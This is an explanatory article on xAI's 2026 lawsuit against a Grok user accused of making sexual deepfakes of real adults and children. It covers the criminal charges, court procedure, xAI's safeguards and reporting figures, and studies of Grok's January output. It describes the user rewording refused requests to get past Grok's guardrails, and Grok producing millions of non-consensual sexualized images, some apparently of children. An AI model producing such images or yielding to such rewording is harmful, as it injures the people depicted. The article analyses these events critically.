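# xAI's July 2026 lawsuit against a Grok user: the claims, the remedies sought and what xAI must prove

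## The lawsuit, the parties and the state of the case

On July 14, 2026, the artificial intelligence company xAI filed a civil lawsuit in a federal court in Texas against a Grok user from South Carolina. The company alleges that he used Grok, its AI system, to make sexual images of real adults and children from ordinary photographs, and argues that this broke the contract it says every Grok user accepts. South Carolina is separately prosecuting him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. There is no known finding against him in either case.

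xAI's suit is one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material, according to Brittain's Reuters report, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) described it as the first over what a company's own system produced. The closest earlier case is probably Microsoft's 2024 suit, which Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) compared with xAI's. Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator to make harmful pictures. Tech Brew found no evidence of hacking in the Grok case, where xAI's complaint is about what the man typed and uploaded.

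In early January 2026, about six months before xAI sued, reports spread that Grok was turning photographs of real women and children into sexual images at users' request. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) recounts that regulators in California, Britain, Ireland and the European Union then opened investigations. The city of Baltimore has sued xAI over the same kind of output. Who is responsible for Grok's images is disputed in all of these lawsuits, including this one, where xAI is the plaintiff.

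### Grok and the company behind it

Grok is a chatbot that also generates and edits images and video. A user types a request, or "prompt", and may upload a photograph for the system to work from. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. People can use Grok through its own website and apps, and inside X, the social network Musk owns through the same group of companies.

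SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. In early July, xAI rebranded as SpaceXAI, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026) reported. The company filed the lawsuit about a week later under its old name. On October 4, Musk agreed to a user's suggestion to rename it again, to SpaceXSI. President Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

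That name change has since gone through. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, identifies the company contracting with users as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. A name change does not by itself end a company's contracts or pending lawsuits. xAI is the least confusing name to use throughout, since the company sued under that name and nearly all the coverage uses it.

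### What a complaint is, and what xAI has to prove

A complaint opens a civil lawsuit by setting out what the plaintiff, here xAI, alleges and what it wants the court to order. It is one side's account and proves nothing by itself. Early in the case, a judge may assume that the alleged facts are true, but only to decide whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. After that, the plaintiff needs evidence, such as account records or sworn testimony, which the defendant can contest. xAI's complaint is 12 pages long. According to Tech Brew, it opens with a screenshot of a January 2026 post in which Musk warned of consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content.

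xAI asks the court for four things. It wants damages, in an amount it has not specified. It wants a declaration, meaning a binding statement by the court, that the defendant broke its terms. It wants a permanent injunction, a lasting court order, to keep him off Grok; Quartz (2026) lists these three requests together. And it wants him to pay its legal costs if people depicted in the images sue the company, as Engadget reported.

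xAI's main claim is breach of contract. Its current terms apply Texas law to disputes with users. Under that law, a plaintiff seeking damages for breach must show that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the defendant broke the contract, and that the breach caused it a loss. The claim for damages fails if any one of these is missing, however bad the defendant's conduct was.

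xAI has to persuade the judge or jury that each point is more likely true than not. This is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases, called a "preponderance of the evidence". A prosecutor has to meet a far higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because a conviction, unlike a civil judgment for breach of contract, can send a person to prison.

Because the two standards differ, a South Carolina jury could acquit the defendant and a Texas court could still find, on much the same evidence, that he broke xAI's terms. A conviction might help xAI considerably, since courts often treat facts that a criminal court necessarily decided as settled in a later civil case. But that would cover only those facts, and the public account of the charges includes nothing about Grok.

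### The criminal charges

xAI alleges that the defendant misused Grok from December 8, 2025 until February 18, 2026, a little over ten weeks. Investigators arrested him on February 26, eight days after the last use that xAI alleges. The state announced the arrest on March 9, and xAI sued about four and a half months after the arrest.

The best source for the charges is the South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026), which covers four men in what the office calls unrelated cases. The defendant faces three counts of second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor and five counts of third-degree. All eight are felonies, and each carries up to 10 years in prison. Broadly, the second-degree offense covers making or distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the third-degree offense covers possessing it. CSAM means sexual images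 or videos of children, including those made or altered with AI.

Investigators say that the defendant both possessed and distributed CSAM. Engadget reported the distribution as fact, but it is an accusation that the state still has to prove. Attorney General Alan Wilson, whose office is prosecuting the case, stressed that all defendants are presumed innocent unless and until a court finds them guilty.

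Reports from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) led investigators to the defendant. NCMEC receives tips about suspected CSAM in the United States, many of them from technology companies, and passes them to police. xAI may have sent the tip in this case, but it could equally have come from another service. Wilson's office did not mention Grok or say who made the reports. It also did not indicate whether AI had produced any of the files behind the charges. Judging only by how closely the dates fit, the prosecution and the lawsuit likely overlap to some extent.

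### The court and the judge

xAI filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, as Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported for CNN. More exactly, it chose the district's Wichita Falls Division, and the court assigned the case at once to Judge Reed O'Connor. Those two details come from Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, an opinion piece on a technology policy blog that is openly hostile to the lawsuit and calls O'Connor Musk's "favorite judge".

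The jibe has some basis. Most federal courts assign cases to judges at random. The Northern District of Texas assigns them according to the division in which the plaintiff files, as Fortune (2026) explained in an article on a different Grok lawsuit. In a division with very few judges, a plaintiff can therefore largely choose the judge by choosing where to file. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists an earlier contract suit by xAI in the same district, also before O'Connor, against a woman who had sued the company in New York. In April she asked the court to dismiss that case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying".

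Fortune reported that O'Connor has handled several suits involving X and that ethics experts have raised possible conflicts of interest because he has owned Tesla stock. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, is not a party to this case. xAI can point to its terms to explain why it filed in Wichita Falls. They send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, and the city is the seat of one of them. Distance may be the more practical difficulty for the defendant, who would have to fight the case roughly a thousand miles from home. He also has no right to a lawyer at public expense in a contract suit.

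xAI's contract case is in federal court. Contract claims rest on state law, and a federal court can normally hear one only if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. If xAI relies on that route, as a plaintiff with a pure contract claim nearly always must, it has to claim in good faith that the dispute is worth more than $75,000, even though its damages are "unspecified". The value of the ban and of the promised legal costs may count toward that sum, so it is a poor guide to how much xAI has actually lost.

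### Where the case stands

As of December 6, 2026, there were no known news reports of an answer from the defendant, a default, a pause in the case or a ruling. The court's docket may contain entries that journalists have not reported. There were also no known reports of a plea, verdict or dismissal in the criminal case, though a state prosecution can easily end without national coverage. The Next Web wrote two days after xAI sued that the defendant had not publicly responded, and no known report since then mentions a response.

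The lack of press reports of a response does not mean that he has missed a deadline. A defendant's time to respond starts when the plaintiff serves him, which means formally delivering the complaint and a court summons. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gave xAI 90 days from filing to do this, so until about mid-October. He then had 21 days to answer, which put the deadline in early November at the latest. If he agreed to do without formal service, he had 60 days from xAI's request, or until mid-December at the latest. Judges can also extend these deadlines, and often do so routinely.

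If a defendant misses the deadline, the plaintiff can win without a trial. First the court clerk records a default, a formal note that the defendant has failed to respond. Then the plaintiff asks for a default judgment, and the court treats the defendant as having admitted the properly alleged facts in the complaint. Here, those could include the alleged false identities and the alleged attempts to get around Grok's refusals, without any witness being questioned about them.

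A defendant who defaults, however, admits only the alleged facts, not the plaintiff's view of the law or the size of its losses. O'Connor would still have to find that the court has jurisdiction over a resident of South Carolina and that the alleged facts amount to a breach under Texas law. xAI would have to present evidence of its losses, since it put no figure on its damages. The court could not award anything beyond what the complaint asks for. Because nobody argues the other side in a default, a doubtful contract term gets less scrutiny than it would in a contested case. A defendant who responds late can ask the court to set the default aside for good cause, but this becomes considerably harder once there is a judgment.

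A man facing criminal charges has reason to hesitate before answering a lawsuit. His answer must admit or deny the plaintiff's allegations one by one. xAI could later demand documents from him and question him under oath, and prosecutors could use what he said. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets him refuse to give answers that might incriminate him, in civil and criminal cases alike. But a civil judge or jury, unlike a criminal jury, may hold his silence against him, which could help xAI win the lawsuit.

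The usual solution is a stay, a court order that pauses the civil case until the criminal one is over. A stay is not automatic. Federal judges in Texas commonly weigh how far the two cases overlap, how far the prosecution has advanced, how delay would harm the plaintiff, how proceeding would burden the defendant, and the interests of the court and the public. Several of these factors seem to favor the defendant. His eight counts could add up to 80 years, although a court may let sentences run at the same time. xAI can close his accounts without a court order, so a delay would do it little harm in that respect.

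The overlap is harder to judge while little is public about the files in the criminal case. Judges are also most willing to grant a stay after an indictment, a grand jury's formal accusation, and the March announcement covered only the arrest and the charges. Somebody would also have to request the stay. The defendant has a lawyer in the South Carolina criminal case, whom CNN contacted for comment, according to Maruf, but that lawyer is not obliged to represent him in Texas. If the defendant stays silent to protect himself in the criminal case and nobody requests a stay of the lawsuit, he risks a default judgment.

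## What xAI says the defendant did

xAI alleges that the defendant opened accounts, uploaded photographs and asked Grok for sexual versions of them. According to xAI, Grok refused many of the requests, but he reworded them and eventually obtained explicit material. Unless he answers the lawsuit, the court will have only xAI's account of how he used Grok. The public knows these allegations mostly through short quotations in news reports.

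### The alleged sequence

According to The Next Web, the complaint alleges that the defendant "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities". Engadget reports that there were two. The coverage doesn't explain what was false about the identities, such as whether he invented a name or used another person's details. It also doesn't specify whether he had both accounts from the start or opened the second after xAI had closed the first. Opening the second after a ban would look much worse for him, because someone who returns under a new name can hardly claim he didn't know he had broken a rule.

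Because of the false names, xAI must also prove that the defendant used both accounts. An IP address usually identifies a household rather than a person, so payment details are better evidence. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* reports that xAI limited Grok's image editing to paying users on January 9. If that limit covered his use of Grok, xAI should have payment records for nearly six weeks of the alleged use.

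He then allegedly uploaded non-sexual photographs of numerous adults and minors. Reports don't give the number of photographs or people. According to the complaint, the people depicted did not know or consent. xAI could hardly learn this from its own records, since a photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented. Children cannot consent, but if xAI relies on a term that depends on consent, it may need the adults' testimony or evidence of how he got the pictures.

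Engadget reports that he then allegedly asked Grok to sexualize the people in the photographs, both by altering the photographs and by making new images and videos of them. According to the complaint, Grok refused on "numerous occasions". xAI says he responded by repeatedly submitting altered requests, and it calls his prompts "misleading".

xAI alleges that this worked. Maruf quotes the complaint as saying that he broke the terms by "leveraging Grok to generate non-consensual sexually explicit images and CSAM". Brittain summarized the allegations more cautiously: the defendant tried to make explicit deepfakes of adults and minors, and created sexual images of adults. The complaint's own words are the better guide to what xAI alleges, but the difference hints at a gap. Engadget recounts one refused request from the filing, and its account stops at the further attempts. No passage in the coverage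 follows a particular request from a refusal to a finished image. xAI will probably have to do that for at least some of the images if it wants to prove both that he obtained them and that he got around a safeguard to do so.

In the complaint, xAI also accuses him of distributing the material, according to excerpts published by Techdirt. The coverage gives no details of where or to whom. xAI's records might show that he created a file and perhaps that he downloaded it, but they would not normally show what he did with it on another service. xAI therefore likely relies on investigators' findings for this accusation.

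One allegation ties the lawsuit directly to the prosecution. According to The Verge's *xAI sues a man for using Grok to generate CSAM ‘deepfakes’*, the complaint claims that "at least some" of the images related to the criminal charges "were generated or altered" with Grok. So far this is only xAI's allegation. If it is true, the two cases overlap a good deal, which would strengthen any request for a stay and make a conviction more useful to xAI.

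Some coverage reports these allegations as facts. Besides treating the distribution charge as fact, Engadget wrote, without attributing the statement to xAI, that the defendant kept making sexualized images after the company tightened Grok's restrictions in January. Deepfake Watch describes him as a man "with false accounts". Nobody has yet proved either point in court.

### Why the refusals matter to xAI

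In its complaint, xAI alleges that the defendant acted "knowingly and intentionally". It accuses him of "repeated, deliberate, and unconscionable violations" and calls his conduct a "calculated scheme". To win its breach of contract claim under Texas law, xAI does not have to show that he acted on purpose.

The refusals are the main support for that language in the public account. A user whose requests always succeeded could say he assumed the product allowed whatever it produced. That excuse is much harder to believe from someone who was refused, reworded the request and tried again. If xAI can show that pattern, it has good evidence that he knew the use was forbidden and went ahead anyway.

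Intent helps xAI with more than proving breach. It bears on how likely the defendant is to do it again, which a judge will want to know when deciding whether to ban him from Grok. It also helps xAI answer the most obvious defense, that its own system made the images. xAI argues that Grok's safeguards engaged and a determined user defeated them, which shifts responsibility to him. The Next Web observed that xAI doesn't argue that Grok cannot produce such material.

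How much the refusals prove depends partly on what the defendant saw. According to the complaint, Grok refused because the material violated its "content moderation guardrails". A message telling him this would be stronger evidence that he knew of the rule than a generic error notice, but the coverage doesn't give the wording. People also reword refused requests for innocent reasons, since AI systems sometimes refuse harmless ones. That explanation is very weak for sexual images of real children, which people already know are forbidden. The messages could matter more for the images of adults. Even if a clear refusal showed that he knew of a rule, xAI would still have to prove that he had agreed to a contract.

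### The other reading

The same refusals can count against xAI, because a safeguard that a user can get past by rewording his request is weak. The Next Web described the alleged method as rephrasing until something worked, and asked whether a company should release an image system that a "persistent amateur" can get to produce such images. Tech Brew found the complaint "a little hazy" about what the safeguards were.

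Tech Brew also quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". This description fits poorly with the rest of the complaint, because xAI decides what Grok refuses, so users don't fully control it. The more xAI relies on its safeguards, the more reason a court has to ask how good they were.

The alleged use began on December 8, three weeks before xAI switched on a one-click image-editing feature that, according to Deepfake Watch, set off the wider scandal, so the feature cannot explain all of that use. The alleged use also continued for five weeks after xAI added technical limits on January 14, about half of the whole period. On the day xAI added the limits, Musk wrote that when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" has unexpected results, "we fix the bug immediately". If the defendant was still obtaining explicit images in February, the fix did not stop him.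 JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) says that Grok went on producing non-consensual sexual images after the January restrictions. But all of the defendant's successful requests may have come before January 14, with Grok refusing everything after that. The coverage gives start and end dates for the alleged use, but no dates for individual images.

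Evidence also suggests that other users did not need to be very persistent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated over 11 days around the new year. It estimated from the sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. That volume is hard to reconcile with safeguards that only a determined schemer could defeat. However, "sexualized" is a broader category than "explicit", and a sample of finished images cannot show how many requests Grok refused.

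Oregon and Virginia have since gone further and alleged that the weakness was deliberate. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that the two states' Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Dupré (2026) wrote that both states accuse the companies of intentionally giving Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. These claims are as unproven as xAI's claims against the defendant. If the states proved them, xAI would find it much harder to present itself as a company whose safeguards a user had to defeat.

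The complaint concerns use of Grok that ended in February, almost five months before xAI sued, so it isn't an admission about what Grok could do in July. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* goes too far in arguing that by suing, xAI was acknowledging that people could still make CSAM with Grok.

The defendant may have deliberately worked around a safeguard that was also poor. "Both things can be true," The Next Web wrote, and that seems right. Weak safeguards would probably not defeat the claim of breach, because someone who promises not to do something breaks the promise by doing it, however easy it was. Weak safeguards could still reduce what xAI recovers, because xAI would find it harder to show that its legal exposure and damaged reputation came from this one user and not from the product.

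### What the reports leave out

The most important missing fact is how often Grok refused, since "numerous occasions" could describe a small or large share of the defendant's requests. Suppose he made 1,000 forbidden requests. If Grok refused 990 of them, the safeguards mostly worked and he plainly continued despite repeated warnings. If it refused only 10, the safeguards hardly worked, and he could more plausibly say that the refusals looked like glitches.

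xAI should have records that would settle this and most of the other open points.

| What is missing | Company records that would settle it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many requests Grok refused and how many succeeded | Logs of each request, with its time, the safeguards' response and any image or video produced | Shows how strong the safeguards were, and whether he obtained explicit images after January 14 |
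| When xAI noticed | Automatic alerts on the two accounts, and the notes of any employee who reviewed them | Shows whether xAI could have prevented some of its losses by acting sooner |
| When xAI closed the accounts | Opening, suspension and termination records for each account | Shows whether he came back after a ban, and whether xAI or something else ended the use |
| Whether xAI's reports led to the arrest | Its copies of any reports to NCMEC, and any police requests for his data | Tests xAI's picture of itself as a company that catches abusers |

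"Noticed" could mean that an automatic filter flagged a request or that an employee looked at it, which may happen weeks later. A refusal alone doesn't show that anyone at xAI knew about this user. The date a person knew is probably the one that counts. Under Texas law, a plaintiff can't recover losses it could have avoided with reasonable effort, but the defendant would have to prove that xAI failed to make that effort.

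xAI may well have had a part in the arrest. The A.V. Club, relaying a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says that the company assisted in it. "Assisted" could mean that xAI sent the report that first led police to him. It could also mean that another company did so, and xAI later handed over account data when investigators asked. The South Carolina Attorney General has not named the sender. xAI's own files would show whether it reported him and when. To establish that its report started the investigation, somebody would have to match the report's number to the one in the police file, which his lawyer in the criminal case could normally obtain.

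The arrest was on February 26, though some coverage dates it to March, when the state announced it. February 26 is only eight days after the last alleged use, on February 18, which makes xAI's role a more pressing question. If a report from xAI started the investigation, the company may have sent it at the very end of the alleged use, in which case police moved fast. Or it may have sent the report earlier, and he was able to keep using Grok afterwards. There can be a good reason for that, since investigators sometimes ask a company to leave an account open to avoid alerting a suspect. xAI may have shut him out on February 18, but he could also have stopped on his own.

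None of these gaps makes the complaint defective. Federal rules require only a short and plain statement of a contract claim, with enough facts to make it plausible, and a plaintiff can provide the logs later. Federal law tightly restricts who may hold or copy CSAM, so xAI could not simply attach the images to a filing and would probably have to prove much of its case through logs and testimony. The defendant can demand the logs if he contests the case, but if he defaults, xAI will largely decide which of them the judge sees.

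## The measures against abuse that xAI describes

In the passage of the complaint that Techdirt published, xAI says it generally responds to abuse of Grok by suspending or terminating accounts, reporting suspected CSAM to NCMEC and, "when necessary", suing. Elsewhere the complaint describes Grok's own refusals. xAI could prove a breach of contract without most of this, so the description probably serves its wider argument that it polices its product responsibly.

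The complaint opens with a post by Musk, which Maruf dates to January 6, 2026. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload ...". The comparison favors xAI, because a platform only carries a picture that a user uploads, whereas Grok makes the picture. Techdirt also objected that Musk had joined in the fad around the turn of the year by asking Grok for a joke picture of himself.

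### From refusal to lawsuit

Refusal is the only one of these measures that can stop an image from being made. Developers train a chatbot to decline certain requests and give it instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. They can also add separate filters that check the request, the uploaded photograph or the finished image. It is unclear which of these methods blocked the defendant's requests.

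Virginia, one of the two states that sued Musk's companies in November, alleges that Grok's instructions were lax. Its lawsuit cites published system prompts that told Grok to "assume good intent" and put minimal limits on sexual content (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). It makes sense to tell a chatbot to assume good intent so that it doesn't refuse harmless questions. The instruction suits requests to edit photographs of real people much less well, because the system can't tell whether those people agreed.

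A suspension locks a user out, often only temporarily, while a termination closes the account permanently. As quoted, the complaint gives a number only for suspensions, so some of those users may have returned. Both measures apply to accounts, so a banned user can get around them by opening another account under a false identity. xAI alleges that the defendant opened more than one account under false identities.

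A report to NCMEC can lead to a police investigation, in which officers can search a home and seize devices. Lawsuits are the rarest measure. As far as is known, xAI has sued only one user over what he made with Grok, in a year when it says it suspended more than 52,000 accounts. Lawsuits will probably stay rare because they are slow and expensive, and few users could pay a large judgment.

### The enforcement figures

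xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests". That works out at about 1.4 reports for each suspended account and one arrest for roughly every 300 reports. If the count runs from January 1 to July 14, the day xAI sued, the company made about 377 reports a day.

The number of reports doesn't match what xAI told the US Senate three months earlier. Grassley (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company on April 8 to ask how it was improving its reports. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs in the Americas, replied on April 22 that xAI had made over 135,000 reports in 2025 and "over 127,000" already in 2026.

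A running total cannot fall from 127,000 in April to 73,604 in July, so either the two figures count different things or one of them is wrong. xAI does not appear to have publicly explained the gap. Resubmitted reports may account for much of it. Fernández wrote that by January 10 the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. The letter may have counted those as 2026 reports, and the complaint may have left them out. xAI could also have withdrawn some reports after April.

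The 2025 total comes to about 370 reports a day. xAI was reporting at almost the same rate in 2026 by the complaint's count, but about three times as fast by the letter's.

Even a correct total would cover only what xAI found, and a rise could mean more abuse, better detection or both. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is or how many children suffered abuse.

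It is also unclear from the total how many reports concern images that Grok made. Some may concern an existing abuse image that a user uploaded, or a request that Grok refused. National figures suggest that finished AI images are a small part of what companies report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. This count excludes 1.1 million reports from Amazon about material in AI training data.

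The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) breaks down those 182,000. Over 145,000 concerned users who put an existing CSAM file through an AI system without typing a request. About 30,000 were attempts to create new material from an uploaded file and a typed request. Only about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. No such breakdown is known for xAI.

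The number of reports also doesn't show how many people or images were involved. OpenAI notes alongside its figures that it may submit several reports about the same user or file, and that one report may cover many files. Some reports are mistaken. Amazon later reviewed its 1.1 million reports and found that 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). That left 4,376 confirmed cases. Amazon's system was unusual because it scanned training data, so xAI's error rate is probably much lower, but the quoted parts of the complaint don't give one.

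The number of arrests is the hardest figure to interpret. xAI describes its reports as "resulting in" the arrests, but several companies may report the same person, and police may already be investigating him. Cases can take months, so some of the 2026 arrests may have started with reports from 2025. xAI's use of "at least" is fair, because police don't always tell a company what happened after its report.

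One arrest per 300 reports may also sound worse than it is. Only 9% of the reports NCMEC received in 2025 led to the United States. If the same share applied to xAI's 73,604 reports, about 6,600 would concern Americans. If all 244 arrests were also American, there would be one arrest for every 27 of those reports. Both assumptions may well be wrong, but the calculation shows how much the ratio depends on where the users live.

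### The duty to report

xAI has no choice about reporting CSAM that it knows about. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of Title 18, oblige an online company to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains "actual knowledge" of it. Whether an automatic flag that no employee has looked at amounts to actual knowledge is less clear.

A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine. Under the U.S. Code as of January 2026, the maximum for a first failure is $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For later failures, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000. Congress has raised these maximums. In the U.S. Code (2022), the maximum for a first failure was $150,000.

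The statute does not require a company to monitor its users. Shehan (2026) testified for NCMEC before the Senate Judiciary Committee in March that companies also don't have to look for child exploitation or remove it after someone reports it. They don't even have to send NCMEC "timely, substantive, consistent information", so a company can meet its reporting duty with a report that is nearly useless to police.

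xAI deserves some credit for its count, because a company that never looked would have little to report. But once it knew of apparent CSAM, it had to report it. The duty also covers only the sexual exploitation of children. Much of the complaint concerns images of adults, for whom NCMEC reports are no remedy.

### xAI beside other companies

NCMEC's latest figures by company are for 2025, so nobody can yet check the complaint's 2026 total against them. Grassley's committee published the figures for eight companies in April, along with the problems NCMEC had found in their reports.

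| Company | Reports in 2025 | A main problem, according to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of material unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No information on location or suspects |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little detail in reports that involved chats |
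| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing location or account details in reports on chats |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% unusable at first, for lack of user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location information in only 4% of reports |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Failure to identify child victims in reports on chats |

xAI's share was about 0.6% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received that year. Most of the companies above it run large social networks or messaging services, where people exchange far more files than they do with a chatbot. OpenAI is a closer match. It made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, slightly more than xAI claims for the first six and a half months of 2026. ChatGPT has many more users than Grok, so xAI's rate per user was probably higher. That could reflect more thorough detection or more abuse.

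The quality of xAI's reports is a bigger concern than their number. NCMEC told the committee that more than 90% of the 2025 reports, as first sent, contained too little information about the user for police to act on. NCMEC met xAI's staff at the company's headquarters and "ultimately was forced to escalate the situation to X Corp.", the sister company that runs the social network X. xAI then resent all its past reports with more detail, including location.

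Fernández gave a more favorable account of the same episode. He wrote that NCMEC gave its feedback in late 2025 and xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting". He also wrote that xAI had rebuilt its systems so that every 2026 report contained the fuller set of data, with names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, and that it had added IP addresses to its reports.

NCMEC agrees that xAI has improved. In its 2025 report, it noted "significant reporting improvements" in early 2026, and in August it told Grassley that xAI now gave location information in the majority of its reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, xAI had also begun to include the prompts behind generated images where relevant. Prompts can help investigators show what a user was trying to make when the finished image may not make that clear.

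The defendant's alleged use began on December 8, 2025, before xAI had finished the repair. If xAI reported him that month, its first report may well have lacked the details police needed to find him, and NCMEC may not have received the fuller version until weeks later. That could explain part of the gap between the start of the alleged use and his arrest on February 26.

### The allegation of a deficient report

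The most specific allegation that xAI's reporting failed appears in a class action against the company and concerns a different user from the one xAI sued. The plaintiffs, who sue under pseudonyms, expanded their complaint a week before xAI filed its own suit. The complaint alleges that the man made about 7,000 sexual images and videos of one plaintiff from a single photograph of her as a child.

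Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), a report by NPR, says the plaintiffs allege that xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about this, in February 2026, and that the tip contained none of the abusive images. Techdirt relays the claim that xAI attached only the original photograph. Police then asked repeatedly for the man's IP address, and also for the generated images, but xAI allegedly did not provide them. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) adds that, according to the plaintiffs, xAI's system seemingly raised no alarm until he made an especially extreme request.

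These allegations are unproven and come from people seeking damages from xAI. If they are accurate, they contradict the company's letter to Grassley, because the tip dates from February 2026, after the point when, according to Fernández, every report contained the fuller data. The company's silence toward police may have an innocent explanation. Fernández wrote that xAI helps investigators "pursuant to appropriate legal process", so it may have been waiting for a warrant or subpoena. That would not explain why the tip contained so little information.

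xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and NCMEC declined to discuss the case. Even if the plaintiffs are right, xAI may not have broken the reporting law, which requires a report but not a useful one. A single case also can't show how xAI handled its other reports. It does show why a total of 73,604 reports is weak evidence of how much the company helped the police.

### How much Grok produced in January

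The best evidence about the images Grok did produce is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It covers the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, when X users could have Grok edit other people's photographs with one click. The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of all the images that Grok generated and posted on X in that time, including those that didn't start from a photograph.

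An AI tool then picked out photorealistic, sexualized images of people. It found 12,995, or 65% of the sample, and the Center based its estimate of about 3 million on that share. The tool's F1 score, which combines how many of its hits were right with how many of the sexualized images it caught, was 95%. For children, the researchers checked images by hand and counted only those whose subject was clearly under 18. They found 101 and based the estimate of about 23,000 on that count. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the real number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

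The definition of "sexualized" covered sexual poses and situations, but also any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so many of the images were neither explicit nor illegal. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualized. They also could not see images that users made privately in Grok's own app.

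The New York Times (2026) ran 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's estimate of roughly 270,000 a day also includes men and children, and the two separate estimates are close enough that the scale is hard to dispute.

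Musk wrote in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", adding "Literally zero", according to The Next Web. The Center's figure doesn't strictly refute this, because an image could count as sexualized without nudity, the researchers avoided opening possible CSAM, and Musk was speaking only of what he knew. His statement is harder to reconcile with his own company's lawsuit, which alleges that a user was making CSAM with Grok at some point between early December and mid-February.

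The Center estimated about 2,100 sexualized images of children a day, and xAI made 377 reports a day. The difference doesn't measure how much xAI missed, because many of those images probably fell short of the legal definition of CSAM and a single report can cover hundreds of files.

### The January restrictions and later tests

xAI restricted Grok's image editing in two steps. On January 9 it limited editing on X to paying users, and on January 14 it added technical limits meant to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs. Virginia argues that the first step did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable".

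From the start, the second step's limits applied on X, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the European research group AI Forensics had also found that users got around the ban by going to Grok's website or to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

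Nine reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3. The chatbot still produced sexualized images at times, even when the reporters warned that the people shown had not consented. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Both findings date from the period when the defendant allegedly used Grok. They suggest that in early February the limits held fairly well in public but much less well in private.

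In June the magazine WIRED found that Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the limits were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. In preliminary findings, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. WIRED examined what the site hosted, so its findings can't show how often Grok refused requests.

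In July, NPR tested chatbots with a simple request to put someone in swimwear. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, while the free version of Grok returned an error loading images. It is unclear whether the error was a refusal, and a paying user might have had a different result.

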